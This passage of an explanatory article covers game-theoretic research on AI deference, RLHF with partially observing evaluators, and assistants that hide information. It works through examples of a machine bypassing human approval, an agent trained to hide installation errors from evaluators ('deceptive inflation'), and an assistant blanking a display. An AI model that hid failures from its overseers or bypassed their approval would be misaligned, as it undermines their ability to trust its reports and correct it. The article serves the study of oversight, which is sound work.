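Garber and colleagues argue that this behaviour can be a problem even though it maximizes the human's payoff, because the payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about. The behaviour also makes oversight harder, because if even a perfectly aligned machine sometimes bypasses the human, the human can't treat a bypass as proof that something is wrong.

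### When deference returns

Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer in optimal play if its observations are *redundant*, meaning that they add no information about the situation once we know what the human observed. The human doesn't have to know everything, or even what the machine saw.

To see why, suppose the machine could also see the human's observation. This extra information can't lower the best payoff the pair could achieve. The human would then know as much as the machine, so they could make every decision themselves without any loss. But the human needs only their own observation to do this, so letting them decide works just as well when the machine can't see that observation. Similarly, if the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the machine never defers.

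Full communication from the machine to the human has the same effect as redundancy. If the machine could tell the human which type of code it had, the human could run the code only when it was compatible, for an average payoff of 2. But if the human can communicate everything they observe, the machine can make all the decisions and never needs to defer. The machine therefore has to share its information with the human to preserve human control.

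Between these extremes, a better-informed human doesn't always mean more deference. In another version of the game, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely, and there are two equally likely types of code:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the machine does best to wait with both types of code, and the average payoff is 1. If the human sees the full version number, the machine does best to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees otherwise, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Seeing the full number lets the pair avoid the loss of 5 and accept every other outcome, but only if the machine runs type A without asking. Garber and colleagues also give an example in which the machine defers less when it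 knows less.

### How limited communication can reduce deference

Better communication never lowers the best payoff, but it can reduce deference if the machine can't communicate everything. The following game adapts an example by Garber and colleagues. The machine sees the column and the human sees the row, and all 12 combinations are equally likely.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
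| B2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| B3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| B4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

- **No messages.** The machine always waits, and the human agrees only in row B4. The average payoff is 60/12 = 5.
- **Two possible messages.** The machine uses one message for A1 and the other for A2, so the human can approve the action in exactly the right rows. The machine has no message left for A3, so it acts there without asking. The average payoff is 79/12, or about 6.58. The best the pair can do if the machine always waits is 78/12 = 6.5.
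- **Three possible messages.** The machine can report exactly what it saw, so it always waits, and the average payoff is 83/12, or about 6.92.

With two messages, the machine therefore bypasses the human a third of the time, although it never did so without messages. Garber and colleagues claim that a single additional message can reduce deference from every case to an arbitrarily small share of cases. Their example doesn't establish this, because with the payoffs they print, always waiting ties with the policy that sometimes bypasses the human. Slightly raising the payoff for A3 and B3, as in the table above, breaks the tie.

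These results describe optimal pairs of policies, in which the human can also learn from the machine's decision to wait. In the file-deletion game, for example, a human who knows the machine's policy can infer from a request for approval that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that the problem remains when the human ignores such signals, since giving that human more information can still make the machine defer less and may even lower the human's payoff.

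### Later versions of the game

Later papers change the original model in different ways. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for limited human rationality but gives private information only to the human, so it doesn't cover cases like the file-deletion game. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both players private information. The human knows their own preferences, and the machine knows how good its proposals are likely to be. The machine decides whether to ask, and the human decides whether to override it.

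*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to environments with many states. The machine has a reason to ask because of the rewards it learns from, not because it is uncertain about the human's utility, as in the original game. Designers can therefore encourage deference directly, but the result depends on how well they choose those rewards.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims to guarantee that a machine accepts correction even in the partially observable game. The machine has five objectives in strict order of priority, including deference, truthfulness, keeping the off switch accessible and a limited reward for its task. This doesn't contradict Garber and colleagues, because the machine no longer maximizes only the payoff it shares with the human. In the file-deletion game, a machine that puts deference before its task would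 always wait, and the pair would earn 1 instead of 1.75. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for reliable control, but it will be larger when the machine knows much more than the human.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of a system's behaviour and choose the ones they prefer. An algorithm infers each example's total reward, or *return*, from these choices, then trains the system to maximize return.

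Lang, Foote and colleagues (*When Your AIs Deceive You*, 2024) model what happens when the system sees the full state but the evaluators see only part of it, such as a log file. An evaluator who sees a log forms a belief about what happened and judges the log by its average return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these judgments as if the evaluator had seen the full state. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, training favours the policies that *look* best to the evaluators, even if others are better.

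Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the expected return as it looks to the evaluators. The difference between them has two parts. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which evaluators overestimate the return, counting 0 whenever they don't, and E⁻(π) is the average amount by which they underestimate it. Therefore

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

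- *Deceptive inflation*: the system's policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. It looks better while causing evaluators to overestimate it more.
- *Overjustification*: the system's policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. It avoids being underestimated, but at the expense of what the evaluators really want.

Neither definition requires the system to intend to mislead. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who spends a whole meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but no time remains to discuss what to do next.

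If training picks a suboptimal policy over an optimal one that looks worse, at least one of these failures must occur. The chosen policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

### Installing software with a log

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, for a return of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers. A successful installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can add a command that hides any error message, but evaluators dislike hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts another 1. The total return is 11 after a success, −4 after a visible failure and −5 after a hidden one.

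If the agent hides a failure, the log looks the same as if it had stopped after installing the drivers. Suppose evaluators who see this log think there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure. They then value the log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2. If CUDA installs half the time, hiding errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3 on average, but the evaluators value it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5.

The table compares this case with one in which the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and evaluators are 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure:

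| What the agent does after installing the drivers | 50% success: true return | 50% success: apparent return | 10% success: true return | 10% success: apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should log its errors, but training teaches it to hide them. This is deceptive inflation, and E⁺ rises from 0 to 1.5. In the second case, the agent should stop, but training teaches it to try an installation that will probably fail, because evaluators would suspect a quiet log. This is overjustification, and E⁻ falls from 5.4 to 0.

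Making evaluators more suspicious solves the first case. If they are more than 83% sure that a quiet log hides a failure, training favours honest logging. But with a 10% chance of success, no level of suspicion makes training favour stopping, which is the right result. Below 83%, training favours hiding errors, and above 83%, it favours the attempt with visible errors.

The theory doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but there is some evidence that it does happen. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, cite two experimental studies in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the model of Lang and colleagues to AI agents whose evaluators may not have the time or capacity to assess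 everything the agents did.

### What feedback can and cannot identify

If evaluators see everything, their choices are enough to recover the correct return function up to an additive constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. In the standard model, the probability that they prefer one example to another depends on the difference between the two returns, so enough comparisons determine every difference.

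With partial observations, choices depend only on the average return under the evaluators' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of those beliefs, a return function G̃ fits the feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c.

Here G is the true return function, c is a constant, and G′ is any change to G that could result from changing the rewards and that averages to zero under the evaluators' beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the *ambiguity*. If the ambiguity contains only zero, feedback identifies the returns up to a constant.

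The CUDA example has non-zero ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the error-hiding command. Suppose evaluators who see this log consider the two possibilities equally likely. The true return is 11 in both cases, but the evaluators would give the same feedback if the return were 1 without the command and 21 with it. An agent trained on the second pair of returns, with a 50% chance of success, would value hiding errors at 8 and logging them at −1.5. It would hide errors even though its designers had modelled the evaluators' beliefs perfectly.

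In a similar example with the software package NumPy, the feedback as a whole resolves the ambiguity. Some logs still have two explanations, but the return is the sum of the rewards for individual states, and other logs provide enough information to determine those rewards. Whether feedback is sufficient therefore depends on the whole environment, so one can't judge it from a single ambiguous log.

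### Assistants that interfere with what people see

RLHF can learn the wrong objective and so reward an agent for misleading its evaluators. Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant with the *right* objective would ever keep information from the person it helps. They study *partially observable assistance games*, in which a human and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the human knows, and each may see only part of the world.

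An action *interferes with observations* if another action has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the reverse. For example, covering a thermometer interferes with observations if it changes nothing else.

Emmons and colleagues identify three reasons for an assistant to interfere. One is to communicate something only the assistant knows. Suppose a machine has a dial that shows which of two settings to use. The right setting earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The machine also has a 10% chance of a hidden fault that the assistant can detect, and running it with a fault loses 10. The assistant can't speak, but it can blank the dial.

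If the dial is always visible, running the machine is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 on average, so the human does better by leaving it off. If the assistant blanks the dial only when there is a fault, and the human knows this, the human can turn the machine off when the dial is blank and otherwise use the right setting. The average payoff is then 0.9, the highest possible. To achieve this, the assistant has to hide readings that it could have left visible.

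This seems to contradict a classic theorem that a single decision-maker never does worse with more information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. They prove there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. In the example, blanking the dial hides the right setting only when the human doesn't need it, and lets them learn about the fault.

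An assistant may also have an incentive to hide information so that it can learn what the human wants. Suppose the human always picks the free app when they can see the prices. If the assistant hides the prices, the human's choice reveals which app they like better. This incentive arises when the human considers only the immediate results of their choices. Emmons and colleagues prove that it disappears if the human plays optimally or can communicate their preferences directly.

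The third reason is that people make mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, a standard model of noisy choice, people choose wrongly more often when options are closer in value. Suppose one option is always better than another, by either 3 or 7 units with equal probability. With a typical setting of the model, a person who knows only the average difference of 5 chooses the better option 99.3% of the time and gains 4.97 on average. A person who knows the exact difference chooses correctly 95.3% of the time when it is 3 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average gain of 4.93. The extra detail can only cause mistakes in this case, so the assistant does slightly better by hiding it.

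Emmons and colleagues show that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the rules of the game can still assign correct probabilities to what is happening despite interference. The interference makes them less certain, but not systematically wrong. Someone who takes observations at face value can be misled. They might see the blank dial as a broken display and run the machine anyway.

### Whether designers can model what people believe

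Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluators' beliefs in four small cases, including the two in the CUDA table. Standard RLHF learned a suboptimal policy in all four, while the modified version found the best policy in three. In the other case, where the chance of success was 50%, the modified version still taught the agent to hide errors because the feedback was ambiguous. The feedback was also ambiguous in one of the three successful cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

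These tests used simulated evaluators whose beliefs the researchers knew exactly. For real evaluators, designers would have to estimate the probability an evaluator assigns to every possible course of events given every possible log. With 10 possible states at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10²⁰ courses of events. Beliefs also differ between people, and people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues instead suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that matter to them.

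Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors in the model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. If the ambiguity isn't zero, even a perfect model of those beliefs may not help. In one of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to even worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler method for cases where the only problem is that evaluators can't see everything. During training, the model that learns to predict their judgments receives only what they saw, so it can't mistakenly link their approval to events they knew nothing about. In theory, it could then generalize to complete records of what happened. This is much more practical than specifying every belief, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity, because whether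 the model rates errors that evaluators never see as bad depends on how it generalizes.

Lang and colleagues show that an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's policy and the environment's dynamics would judge the average return correctly, even without observing anything. But they call this case unrealistic, and it would make feedback largely unnecessary, because such an evaluator could calculate the policy's value directly.

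Evaluators can also misjudge behaviour they have fully observed. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observability from errors in predicting what will happen after an interaction. For example, a customer may see every word of an assistant's advice and approve of it, then a week later regret following it. Modelling what the customer believed about the conversation would not correct that error.

Modelling beliefs is therefore a realistic way to reduce the problem when few events are hidden and the evaluators' assumptions are easy to measure. For complex agents, letting people see more seems more promising. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgments based on partial records with fewer, more laborious ones based on full records. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what happened, which would help only if its answers reliably reflected the information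 it had.
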